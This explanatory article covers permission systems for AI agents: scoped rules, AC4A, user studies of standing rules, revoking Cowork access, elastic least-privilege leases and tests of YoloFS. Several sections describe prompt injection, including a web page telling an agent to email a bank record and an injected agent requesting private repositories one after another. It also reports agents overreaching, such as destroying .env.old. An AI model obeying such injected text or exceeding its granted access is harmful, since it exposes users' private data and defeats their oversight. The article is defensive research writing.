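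## How far one answer should reach

A user who allows an access also has to decide how much else the answer should cover. Suppose Ana keeps her home folder on `ask` and wants an assistant to add up her train fares. The agent tries to open the first of the 40 receipts in `~/trains/`, and she is willing to allow it. The table shows what happens as her "yes" covers more.

| What the answer covers | Questions for the 40 receipts | What else the agent can open |
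|---|---|---|
| This access | 40, plus one each time the agent reopens a receipt | Nothing |
| This file | 40 | Nothing |
| The folder `~/trains/` | 1 | Anything else she keeps there, now or later |
| Her home folder | 1 | Her bank file, her SSH key and anything else without a rule of its own |
| Every read on the disk | 1 | Every file her account can read |

Allowing access to the whole folder is a good answer here because Ana happens to keep her receipts together. If they were in a downloads folder among payslips and medical letters, she would have to choose between answering 40 questions and exposing those other files.

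An answer can also cover more kinds of action than the agent asked about. The agent asked to read a receipt, but if Ana saves her answer as `allow`, YoloFS also lets it change the receipts, subject to her final review. `write-ask` is closer to what she agreed to, because it allows reads but still asks her about writes.

Many prompts offer much less choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Some of the proposals borrow the "Always", "Once" and "Never" menu from phones. In early summer 2026, Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action a permission covered and had no way to approve any in advance.

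Choosing "always allow" often approves every use of a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who always allows a file search tool so that an agent can look up prices in a sales folder. The same permission lets the agent search the whole home folder. Claude Code can limit such a rule to one project, but this only controls where the rule is active, so the tool can still search files outside the project.

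Their alternative, ConLeash, checks calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services. When the agent wants to search a file, ConLeash lets the user choose a scope, such as that file or its parent folder, and saves the choice as a rule. If the user chooses the folder, later searches inside it go ahead, and ConLeash prompts the user again before a search outside it. A rule can also pair a source with a destination, so a user can let the agent email brochures from one folder to one customer. Users can add prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to strangers, and later approvals can't override them.

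Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary tool-wide prompts. They chose permanent permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as permanent permissions for a whole tool, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. People seem willing to save an answer when they can limit its scope. They may still have granted as much access overall, because they also saved more rules, and a parent folder can hold far more than the task needs.

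### Asking only for what is missing

Narrow answers are tedious partly because each question covers so little. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system for controlling agents that use online services and web pages. The system can work out every permission an agent's call needs, subtract those the user has already granted, and show the rest.

In AC4A, a permission combines an action, such as reading, with a set of resources. The resources form a tree, so that a year contains months and a month contains days, or a folder contains files. Each application supplies two functions. One lists the permissions that a particular call needs. The other compares one need with one existing grant:

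```
resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining
```

AC4A starts with all the permissions the call needs and applies this function to each grant in turn. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, AC4A blocks it and shows the user what remains. It checks each action separately, so permission to read never counts as permission to write.

Suppose an agent asks for Ana's calendar from 1 January to 15 February 2026, and she has already granted January. Subtracting January from the 46 days requested leaves 15, which Ana can grant without giving access to the rest of the year. If the application counts in whole months, however, the remainder is all of February, and Ana has to grant 13 days that the agent didn't ask for. The comparison function may also report the full need when a grant covers only part of it. This is safe, but it makes Ana consider January again.

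After a refusal, the agent can ask the user for the missing permission, look for a way around it, or propose a permission that a language model has written and wait for approval. In a fourth mode, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, the system grants whatever the model proposes. They say this mode offers no security beyond a log, and they warn that prompt injection could manipulate the model that writes the permissions.

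AC4A's prototype also warns the user when an older, broader permission already covers a new one. If the narrower permission came first, the prototype keeps both. An agent can therefore still access October after a user grants access to October, later grants access to the whole year, and then removes the October permission.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. These examples show how it enforces a grant but don't measure whether people grant less when they see only the remainder. The method also requires determining what a call needs before it runs. A harness could do this for a built-in tool that receives a list of 40 receipts, then ask Ana one question about all of them. It can't do this for `cargo build`. YoloFS detects each file only when a program tries to open it, so it has to ask about the first receipt before the program tries to open the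 other 39.

### A rule on a path and a rule on a command

Zhong and colleagues give an example from Codex in which the saved answer includes no file name. The user wanted to replace the word "hello" in a file named `foo`, in the folder above the project. Codex wrote a short script that checked whether the file existed, changed it with `sed -i` and searched for the new text. `sed` is a standard text-editing program, and `-i` makes it write the result back into the file. The user could choose to approve the script and not be asked again for `sed -i`.

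The user had agreed to one change in one file. The table compares the rule Codex offered with a YoloFS rule that allows access to `foo`, assuming that no sandbox limits the commands and that the home folder is set to `ask`.

| Later action | After a rule for `sed -i` | After a rule for `foo` |
|---|---|---|
| `sed -i` changes `foo` again | Goes through | Goes through |
| A Python script makes the same change to `foo` | Brings a question | Goes through |
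| `sed -i` changes the shell configuration in the home folder | Goes through | Brings a question |
| A hostile build script empties `foo` | Goes through once the user approves the build | Goes through, but YoloFS keeps the original until the final review |

The command rule lets the agent edit files the user never considered, yet still interrupts the user when the agent makes the approved change with another program. The path rule applies whichever program the agent uses. YoloFS names the process in its prompt, but the saved rule contains only a path and a policy. The weakness shows in the last row, where Ana opened her package cache for Cargo and so also opened it to the hostile build script.

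Command rules are still useful for permissions that can't be expressed as a list of files, such as publishing code to one server or restarting one service. A rule for one exact command can be reasonable if the user knows what the command does and the agent can't change what it does. `npm test` is less predictable than it looks, because it runs the project's tests, which the agent may have just edited.

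In practice, people save much broader rules than that. Many of the shell rules in Claude Code users' settings cover either every command or a whole interpreter, and Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent. People wrote these rules by hand, so a badly worded offer in a prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Approval to Abuse* that untrusted project content can widen the reusable permission an agent requests, so the user isn't the only influence on how broad a rule is.

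### When the task changes

A rule that names the right folder and operation for one task can be wrong for another. Ana may be glad to let an agent read the receipts in `~/trains/` to add up her fares. She may object if another agent reads the same receipts while drafting a public post about her year, because they reveal where she was and when.

Phone makers met this problem earlier. Android asks the user for permission when an app first requests a resource such as their location, and can then apply the answer to later uses, even though the answer reflects only the first setting. Someone who shares their location with an app to find a restaurant may not want it checked again that night. Ting Yan, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a 2012 Android study by Felt, Ha and colleagues on how people overlook permissions, and a 2015 field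 study by Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues as evidence that the same action can be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another.

Agents make this harder because they do so many different things. Bagdasaryan (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argues that phone-style permissions, though imperfect, were good enough for programs with a limited role. Whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains, whether the user wants to clear out rubbish or erase sensitive messages, and whether the account is for work. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also based their permission decisions on the task and the environment. The paper recommends keeping permission boundaries when an agent changes its plan, so that an answer given for one plan doesn't silently carry over to another.

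Software could try to infer from a single answer how far the user meant it to apply. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing such designs and uses it to compare six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three simulated users answering the questions. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan's account of the results, a rule that suited one case could fail to fit a later one.

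Brigham and colleagues found no design that worked best in every setting. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could make deciding easier, but the results also depended on whether the simulated users grew tired. Because the users were simulated, the test can reveal rules that generalise badly but not how often real people would accept them.

### Yan's test of rules set in advance

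Yan's own experiment, from August 2026, shows how people use standing rules. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of sorting an inbox, travelling to an airport and finishing some trip plans. The assistant took 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a budget or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. No action affected a real account.

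Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Yan had generated the model's decisions beforehand, so everyone in this group saw the same ten questions.

In the third design, participants set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the journey time, fell outside these categories and ran without participants being asked.

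| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach that went ahead | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |
| Average time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules reduced the number of questions but gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved over per-action approval could also have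 been due to chance. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The rules protected people poorly because most rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask me first" for all four of their rules. Most of the drop in questions came from the five, out of 18, that disappeared because those actions had no category. Of the 13 that the rules could have settled, an average of 10.9 still reached the participant.

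The "ask me first" rules sent 199 cases of overreach to participants, who approved 133 (66.8%). Permissive rules let another 15 run automatically, and "never" rules blocked 31. Participants had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the unwanted actions that went ahead.

Some of these approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about eight example actions. Participants were later asked about 56 cases of overreach that matched an earlier answer of "never", and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have been careless, and Yan can't tell which.

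The private information category shows the downside of "ask me first", because both actions in it were overreach and "never" would have stopped them without blocking any useful work. Ten people chose "never", and 23 chose to be asked. Those 23 couldn't have known which actions would come up, and a general ban on reading private messages could easily have prevented something they wanted.

### Whether fewer questions get better answers

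Yan's results do not support one argument for progressive permission, that people who face fewer questions will read each one more carefully. This table shows the share of participants who approved each case of overreach when they were asked about it.

| Overreach | Per-action approval | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
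| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 66.8% |

The two columns don't cover quite the same people. Everyone in the first group saw all seven questions, but people in the second group saw a question only if their own rule was "ask me first". The people most opposed to sharing private messages had probably chosen "never", which left more willing people to answer. But this can't account for the whole difference. Even if participants had been asked about every action that the rules settled automatically, and had refused them all, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54.3%, still well above 40.3%.

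Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt they had already taken precautions. The first group also saw harmless questions, such as whether to look up the journey time, which may have made the overreach stand out. The harmless questions can't fully explain the difference, because the model review group saw none of the five uncategorised actions either and approved only 46.1%.

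Yan's experiment was too short to test whether asking fewer questions helps people pay attention over a long session. Approval fatigue builds up over time, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, but Yan's participants answered at most 18 questions. Cutting 200 questions to 20 might help even if cutting 18 to 11 does not. Still, Yan's result is evidence against the idea that people's answers improve merely because a rule has removed some of the questions.

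The groups were small, and Yan didn't assign everyone at random. When the standing rules group turned out smaller than the others, Yan put all later recruits into it. Yan repeated the analysis with the 94 people who had joined before that change. Among them, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval, so the later recruits didn't create the gap. But only 16 of those 94 people had standing rules, and the interval ran from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

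A bigger obstacle to applying the result to files is that Yan's rules covered consequences. "Delete something" included both a duplicate itinerary that the user wanted gone and a timesheet that nobody had mentioned, so neither "always" nor "never" suited the whole category. By contrast, a rule for `~/trains/` covers a place the user can open and inspect. Yan's participants also wrote their rules before seeing any action, whereas Ana can save one when a particular program tries to open a particular file. She may find it easier to commit to a rule with a real case in front of her. Yan recommends something similar for future designs. If a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could suggest a rule for that recipient and keep asking about others.

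The `ask` policy in YoloFS still has the same weakness as Yan's "ask me first", because it stops an access only if the user refuses. With an `ask` rule on her home folder, Ana could be tired and approve a request to read her SSH key by mistake. A `deny` rule on the key would block the request without relying on her judgment at that moment. The results support deciding the clearest cases in advance, particularly for secrets that an agent rarely needs, and asking only when the right answer depends on the task.

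### Why per-action approval did better than in Anthropic's experiment

Yan's participants refused 59.7% of the overreach when they had to approve every action. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who also answered prompts one at a time, refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Several differences between the experiments probably contributed to this gap.

- Yan's prompts described consequences in plain words and gave the amount, recipient or data involved. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages". Anthropic's testers had to work out what a shell command would do.
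- Overreach made up seven of Yan's 18 actions, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic replaced one prompt in a whole session.
- Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers believed they were taking part in a coding study and had other work to do.

The two groups were also refusing different things. A person might decline a $12 insurance policy because they don't want it, without noticing that the assistant has exceeded its instructions. In Yan's study, approval of the overreach ranged from 20.6% for a public post to 88.2% for a phone call to the airport, so people were judging how much each action mattered to them as well as whether they had asked for it.

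An online game gives a rough check on how much attention matters. Its players, whose only task was to judge agents' commands, missed about one threat in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. That is much closer to Yan's result than to Anthropic's, even though the players read commands instead of plain descriptions. The comparison is only suggestive, because people who choose to play such a game probably know more about security than most, and its developer concedes that some of the prompts were ambiguous.

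A YoloFS question states what is at stake, like Yan's prompts, since "read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`" names the file and the operation, though this is only clear to someone who knows what an SSH key is. It also interrupts a person who is busy with other work and has found most earlier questions harmless, as Anthropic's prompts do. So neither experiment's refusal rate is a good estimate of how often Ana would refuse a dangerous request.

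## When access ends

A rule that Ana saves in YoloFS applies to later sessions until she removes it. Each rule may suit the task that prompted it, but later tasks run under all the rules she has saved and not removed.

### How saved answers add up

In this invented series, Ana uses one assistant for household jobs. Her home folder is set to `ask`. Whenever the assistant needs a document, she allows access to the folder that contains it and saves that choice.

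| Week | Task | Documents the task needs | Folder she allows | Documents the agent can now open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up train fares | 40 | `~/trains/` (40 documents) | 40 |
| 2 | Check one fare against the bank record | 2 | `~/bank/` (24) | 64 |
| 3 | Fill in a tax form | 6 | `~/tax/` (110) | 174 |
| 4 | Find the washing machine manual | 1 | `~/Downloads/` (900) | 1,074 |
| 5 | List this year's medical appointments | 3 | `~/health/` (35) | 1,109 |
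| 6 | Summarise a web article | 0 | None | 1,109 |

In week 6 the assistant asks Ana nothing. If the article contains a prompt injection, the agent can open her medical letters without asking her, though she may take the lack of questions as a sign that the scheme has learned her preferences. The scheme is still safer than blanket access because a `deny` rule protects her SSH key and the agent must ask before opening folders she has never allowed, but this advantage shrinks with each saved answer.

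Companies have the same problem with their own accounts, where an unneeded permission can stay for years because it causes no error. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 2023 Microsoft report in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

### Few proposals let users take access back

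The survey by Michael and Roesner shows how rarely researchers plan for when access ends. From April to early June 2026, they collected influential papers on agent security and followed the citations to others. They kept 21 of 30 candidates, dropping those that didn't control tool-using agents, didn't let individual users set policies or didn't describe a concrete system. Eight of the 21 were peer-reviewed, 12 were preprints, and one was open-source software without a paper. For each system, they recorded how users state a policy, how the system turns it into rules, and how it enforces those rules.

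Twelve systems are designed to save users effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven use a formal notation for policies, and twelve enforce policies without leaving the decision to a model. No system fully achieves all three aims.

Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those, IsolateGPT and MiniScope, allow it only between sessions, which doesn't help someone who regrets an answer during a long task. Two other systems learn from the user's decisions but offer no way to undo what they have learned. These counts depend on what each paper describes. Researchers building a prototype for a short test have little reason to add a settings page, so the gap may be easy to close.

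Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents. They installed each one in a clean environment, granted a few permissions where they could, and ran tasks that used those permissions. They then revoked the permissions and repeated the tasks to see whether the agent failed. Most of the agents let users change permissions over time, but the controls didn't always work as labeled. In Claude's chat app, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes created an email draft without asking, and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

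Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a newer setting, "Always ask", which the company is rolling out gradually. If the user later chooses "Always allow" for the same tool in a chat or on a phone, that saved choice overrides the setting.

### Folder access in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for work other than programming, such as sorting documents. When Michael and Roesner gave it access to a folder in mid-2026, they found no way to revoke that access within the app. A new session started without access to the folder, but old sessions remained in the app's history and still had their permissions when reopened. As far as they could tell, a user could end the access permanently only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

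Anthropic has since made this less of a problem. On 23 June, Anthropic (2026) added a way to delete Cowork sessions from the sidebar, and deleting an old session should also end its access. Folders attached to a Cowork project open in every new session of that project, but Anthropic's *Organize work with projects* says users can change the list of folders after creating it.

Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, these tasks can reach only the folders a user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open. Closing the app cuts off access at least until the user reopens it. Each attempt to use a local file must also first pass a permission check, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, so a "disconnect" button could take effect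 at the agent's next request.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells people to choose folders carefully and advises some of them to review what they have granted, but it doesn't explain how to disconnect a folder. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list no control for doing so up to 12 November. Cowork may have one anyway, but someone following the safety advice wouldn't learn where to find it. Claude Science, another Anthropic app, handles this better. Anthropic says the app's settings list every standing grant on one page, where the user can revoke it.

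### Grants that end by themselves

A list of grants helps only if Ana remembers to check it. Alternatively, access can end unless she renews it. Suppose she has the assistant add up 40 new train receipts every month for a year, and each run takes less than an hour.

| Type of grant | Questions in the year | When the agent can open the receipts |
|---|---|---|
| One access at a time | 480 | Only when she approves each one |
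| Until the session ends | 12 | For as long as each session lasts |
| One-hour lease on the folder | 12 | For up to an hour after each answer |
| Saved rule | 1 | Always |

One-time grants leave no lasting access, but answering 480 permission requests would exhaust anyone's patience, so these grants are better suited to rare and serious actions. In Cowork's cloud sessions, Anthropic lets organisations impose something similar by turning off lasting "always allow" answers and requiring fresh approval for each action that needs permission.

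Session grants cut permission questions to one a month. They work well if sessions end, but Cowork's old sessions kept their permissions, and anyone who reopened one could use them. A session can also stay open for days while its user moves on to other work.

A lease ends at a set time whether or not the user closes anything, but the right length is hard to choose. A lease that is too short can end halfway through a job and leave some files changed and others not, while one that is too long keeps the folder open after the agent has finished. Linux also checks ordinary file permissions when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open can keep reading it after the permission changes.

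Many companies use leases for their administrators, an arrangement called just-in-time elevation. An administrator normally works with limited permissions and requests a more powerful role for a particular job. The system grants the role automatically or after someone approves it, then withdraws it when the time is up. Microsoft sells a product for this called Privileged Identity Management, and other vendors offer similar tools for agents. On Ana's computer, combining the `ask` policy with a lease would do much the same for files. But an agent may need more access several times within one task, and if a person has to approve each request, they will face frequent prompts again.

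When access expires, the agent always has to ask for some permissions again, and product makers are under pressure to remove these repeat requests. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic listed a bug fix that stopped remote Cowork sessions from asking again about folders the user already trusted.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, from October 2026, presents the most complete model of access that expires. The model is meant to limit access without asking a person each time, by penalizing the agent for the access it holds. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and its worked example comes from a short simulation with settings chosen to show how the model behaves.

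The agent starts with a *baseline*, a small amount of access that it always has without requesting it. The owner sets an *envelope*, the most access the agent can get without a policy change. Within the envelope, the agent can request more access and receive it as a lease. A separate program called the issuer grants and withdraws these leases, so the agent can't extend its own.

The *ceiling* is a list of things the agent must never have. Some are single permissions, such as deleting a code repository, and others are combinations. The main combination comes from Meta's "rule of two", under which a session shouldn't have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, open a private file and send it to someone outside.

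Everything above the baseline has a cost per minute:

```
cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)     (summed over all grants above the baseline)

w = power: read 1, write 3, administer 9
s = 1 / (1 − proximity to the ceiling)
h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−age / T)          (summed over all earlier requests)
```

Power, *w*, reflects what the agent can change. Administering a resource means changing its settings or deciding who may use it. The weights are suggestions, and the paper says their absolute values are arbitrary.

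The multiplier *s*, which the paper calls stiffness, rises with proximity, the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. A session with one of Meta's three ingredients has a proximity of 1/3 and an *s* of 1.5. With two, *s* is 3. A third ingredient would make *s* infinite, so the issuer refuses the request. Because *s* multiplies the whole sum, a grant that brings the session closer to the forbidden combination also increases the amount that each existing grant adds to the total.

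The factor *h*, called hardening, makes it harder to repeat requests. Each earlier request, even a refused one, adds to *h*, and it adds less as its age (the number of minutes between it and the new request) increases. In the paper's example, λ is 0.25 and T is 30 minutes, so a request made a moment ago adds about 0.25 and one made 30 minutes ago adds 0.125.

More powerful access also expires sooner. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by *w*, which gives 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and under 7 for administering. The agent can return access early to stop being charged for it.

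The costs come out of a budget, which in the example holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover the new total cost for ten minutes without a refill. Otherwise, it passes the request to the owner, who can approve extra credit for that purpose. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all access above the baseline.

The idea of pricing access dates back to at least 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to secret documents. But in later versions for office workers, people had to think about prices all day and might use up a budget just before it expired. An agent can consider the price of every action without getting tired, but it has no fear of being audited and no reason of its own to save.

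### An example with files

The paper's example uses GitHub repositories, but the same calculation works for folders. Ana asks her assistant to copy this year's train payments from `~/bank/` to a spreadsheet in `~/budget/`. At the baseline, the assistant can open web pages, so the session already contains untrusted input. Both folders count as sensitive data, and email counts as a way to send information out. The budget starts full, and this is the first task of the day, so no earlier requests affect the calculation.

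| Minute | Event | Calculation | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent leases read access to `~/bank/` | 3 × (1 × 1) | 3 |
| 6 | It adds write access to `~/budget/` | 3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3) | 14 |
| 10 | It finishes and returns both | Nothing above the baseline | 0 |

The write request has a hardening factor of 1.22 because the agent made another request six minutes earlier. The job uses about 74 units, from six minutes at 3 units per minute and four minutes at 14. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240 units.

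If the agent never returns the access, the write lease still ends at minute 26 and the read lease at minute 60. Ana doesn't have to remember to revoke either lease, whereas her saved rule for `~/bank/` would still apply the following year.

The budget barely constrains the agent here. It refills faster than the agent spends it for the first six minutes, then falls to about 564. An agent that ignored the prices would finish the task just as well, so it would need training or instructions to take them into account. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues' test of privilege labels suggests that some models would respond to such information, but the labels in that test had no running cost.

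The budget matters more in an attack. In the paper's simulation, a prompt injection makes a coding agent that is supposed to summarise bug reports request access to one private repository after another. The agent's budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository, and the budget can't cover a ninth. The issuer combines the ninth request with the next 21 and shows the owner a single request for all 22 repositories. The owner doesn't answer, the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to the eight repositories it had.

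By then the agent has had access to each repository for between 11 and 18 minutes, long enough to read it. For access whose misuse can't be undone, the paper recommends putting it under the ceiling or asking for approval each time, because a disclosure can take seconds. Power also poorly reflects how much a folder contains. Reading one bank record and reading a folder of 900 private downloads each have a power of 1.

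### What the agent has already read

When the lease on `~/bank/` ends, the agent can't open the folder again, but the payments are still in its context. Suppose that at minute 15 it opens a web page with a hidden instruction to email Ana's bank record to a stranger. The agent could do this without reopening the folder. A scheme that checked only current permissions could allow the email because the agent no longer has access to private files.

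The elastic model handles this with "sticky" properties. Once a session has included sensitive data, the issuer treats the session as containing sensitive data until it ends, even if the agent has returned the file. Ana's session therefore still has two of the three ingredients of the forbidden combination. Email would add the third, so the issuer refuses to grant it. In the paper's simulated attack, this rule, rather than the budget, stops the agent from publishing the private code.

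The agent can't escape by starting a new session, because the issuer creates one only when the owner begins a task. Any helper agents it starts inherit the same properties. The method also depends on correct labels and, like YoloFS, on controlling every route to the files.

Ending a session must also erase what the agent learned, and current products often keep some of it. Anthropic says that information from a task in Cowork's cloud sessions can carry over to later chats through Claude's memory, unless the user turns memory off before starting. It also says that code in one Claude Science session can read the saved tool results of all the others. If Ana's bank payments were among those results, a new session could start with a clean label and still read them. Deleting the old session helps, but a deleted Cowork task can remain in Anthropic's storage for up to 30 days.

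Sticky properties also block useful work. If Ana asks the same session to email the train total to her accountant, the issuer refuses for the same reason it refused the stranger's request. A new session wouldn't help if it again combined web pages, the bank record and email. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests that the owner could approve a single exception, or that a trusted program could pass only the harmless part, in this case one number, to another session.

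### Changing the baseline

If the assistant leases `~/trains/` for nearly every task, Ana gains little from having the lease expire each time. The model therefore includes a review of past leases, which produces proposals to add such folders to the baseline and to remove baseline access the assistant no longer uses. Ana approves or rejects each proposal, and the new baseline must stay within the ceiling.

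In the household example, such a review would probably have proposed closing `~/Downloads/`, which the assistant needed only once, to find a manual. But the review could also recreate the original problem more slowly if Ana approved one reasonable addition after another. The paper recommends that owners reconsider these additions together from time to time.

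## How the schemes are tested

Each scheme so far saves one thing at the expense of another. Almost any scheme looks good in a test that measures only the saving, so a fair comparison needs six measurements from the same runs:

- Task success: the share of tasks that end with the right result, according to a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own account.
- Questions per task: how often the user has to decide something.
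- Time spent: the user's time on questions, rules and reviews, plus any delay the scheme adds to the agent's work.
- Access granted but not needed: what the agent could open or change without the task requiring it.
- Harmful actions stopped: the share of damaging or unwanted actions that don't go through.
- Needed actions refused: the share of useful actions that don't go through either.

Suppose Ana asks her agent what she spent on trains last month. The agent tries to open ten files. Eight are last month's receipts, from the 40 she keeps in `~/trains/`. It doesn't need the other two, her bank record and a medical letter.

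| Scheme | Right total | Questions | Unneeded reads stopped | Needed reads refused | Access granted but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every file | No | 0 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | None |
| Allows every file | Yes | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | The rest of her disk |
| Asks about each file, and Ana reads the questions | Yes | 10 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | None |
| Asks about each file, and Ana always agrees | Yes | 10 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 2 files |
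| Asks about each folder, and Ana reads the questions | Yes | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 32 older receipts |

A scheme that refuses every file stops both unneeded reads and asks no questions, but the job fails. In the study of standing rules, Yan reported blocked overreach alongside completed required actions because a design can block more overreach by blocking more of everything. A test that records only success and the number of questions gives the same score whether Ana considers each request carefully or always agrees.

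A count of harmful actions also leaves out any that the log missed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether coding agents go beyond what an ordinary, harmless request allows, and it accepts a run only if the log covers every way the agent could do this. In one case, three of four coding agents destroyed a file named `.env.old`.

### The 112 routine tasks

Agent benchmarks usually bypass approval prompts, so they can't be used to count them. Zhong and colleagues therefore wrote a driver, a program that runs each harness in a simulated terminal, reads the screen and answers any permission dialog. Each task starts in a fresh folder and has a three-minute limit. Afterwards, the driver compares the files with the expected result.

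Each of the 112 tasks requires one operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file, or searching a folder. The researchers repeated the operations on paths inside the project, on paths outside it, and through symbolic links, which point to a file or folder elsewhere. A link inside the project can lead out of it, so a harness that checks only the written path may misidentify the location the agent would reach.

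The table gives the success rate and the average number of questions for each type of path. The YoloFS column shows the results for Claude Code with its commands running through YoloFS.

| | YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0.8 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0.7 | 92%, 1.3 |
| Outside the project | 100%, 0.9 | 97%, 1.1 | 100%, 0.8 | 97%, 1.8 | 55%, 2.3 |
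| Through a symbolic link | 95%, 0.8 | 95%, 1.0 | 100%, 0.6 | 86%, 1.7 | 63%, 4.2 |
| All tasks | 99%, 0.4 | 98%, 0.9 | 100%, 0.4 | 96%, 1.3 | 75%, 2.2 |
| Tool calls per task | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

One percentage point is about one task, so YoloFS, Claude Code and Codex succeeded about equally often. Gemini's built-in policy blocks paths outside the project, which explains most of its failures.

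YoloFS asked fewer than half as many questions as Claude Code. Nearly all of the saving came from inside the project, where YoloFS allows everything and holds the changes for review instead of asking. Outside the project, it asked 0.9 questions per task, compared with 1.1 for Claude Code. Listing a folder needs no permission, which keeps the average below one.

Codex asked as few questions as YoloFS because it asks only when a command has to leave its sandbox. The agent often has to run the same command twice, first in the sandbox and then outside it, so Codex needed 1.8 tool calls per task. Approval in Codex lets the whole command run outside the sandbox, while YoloFS grants access only to a path. The test didn't measure how much unneeded access either kind of approval gave.

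### What the question count leaves out

The driver always chose "allow", with "don't ask again" where the harness offered it. This was always the right answer because every task needed the requested access. The test therefore measures how many questions are asked, but not whether people answer YoloFS's questions better than they answer prompts about commands. How well people answer matters more than how many questions they get, because people approve most dangerous commands when they see only the command.

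The definition of a question also favours YoloFS. Zhong and colleagues counted each point at which the agent couldn't continue without the user, which excludes the final review of staged changes because the agent has already finished. About 80 of the 112 tasks change something, and counting one review for each of them would raise YoloFS's average from 0.4 to about 1.1, slightly above Claude Code's. That figure overstates the burden in ordinary use, where one review covers a whole session, but reviewing many files takes longer than answering a prompt.

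Some design choices in the test may have worked against YoloFS. A saved rule helps when later steps use the same folder, but a task with one operation has no later steps. Such short tasks also can't show how much unneeded access builds up over months of saved rules.

The researchers told all the agents to use shell commands because the harnesses have different built-in tools. Claude Code asks for permission to run most shell commands but not to open project files with its built-in Read tool, so it might ask less often when the agent can choose its tools.

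The biggest limitation is that the test used Claude Code 2.1.45, a version from early 2026, before auto mode became the default. A model now reviews most of the shell commands that led to questions in the test, so the current version would probably ask fewer than 0.9 questions per task, and perhaps fewer than YoloFS.

### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

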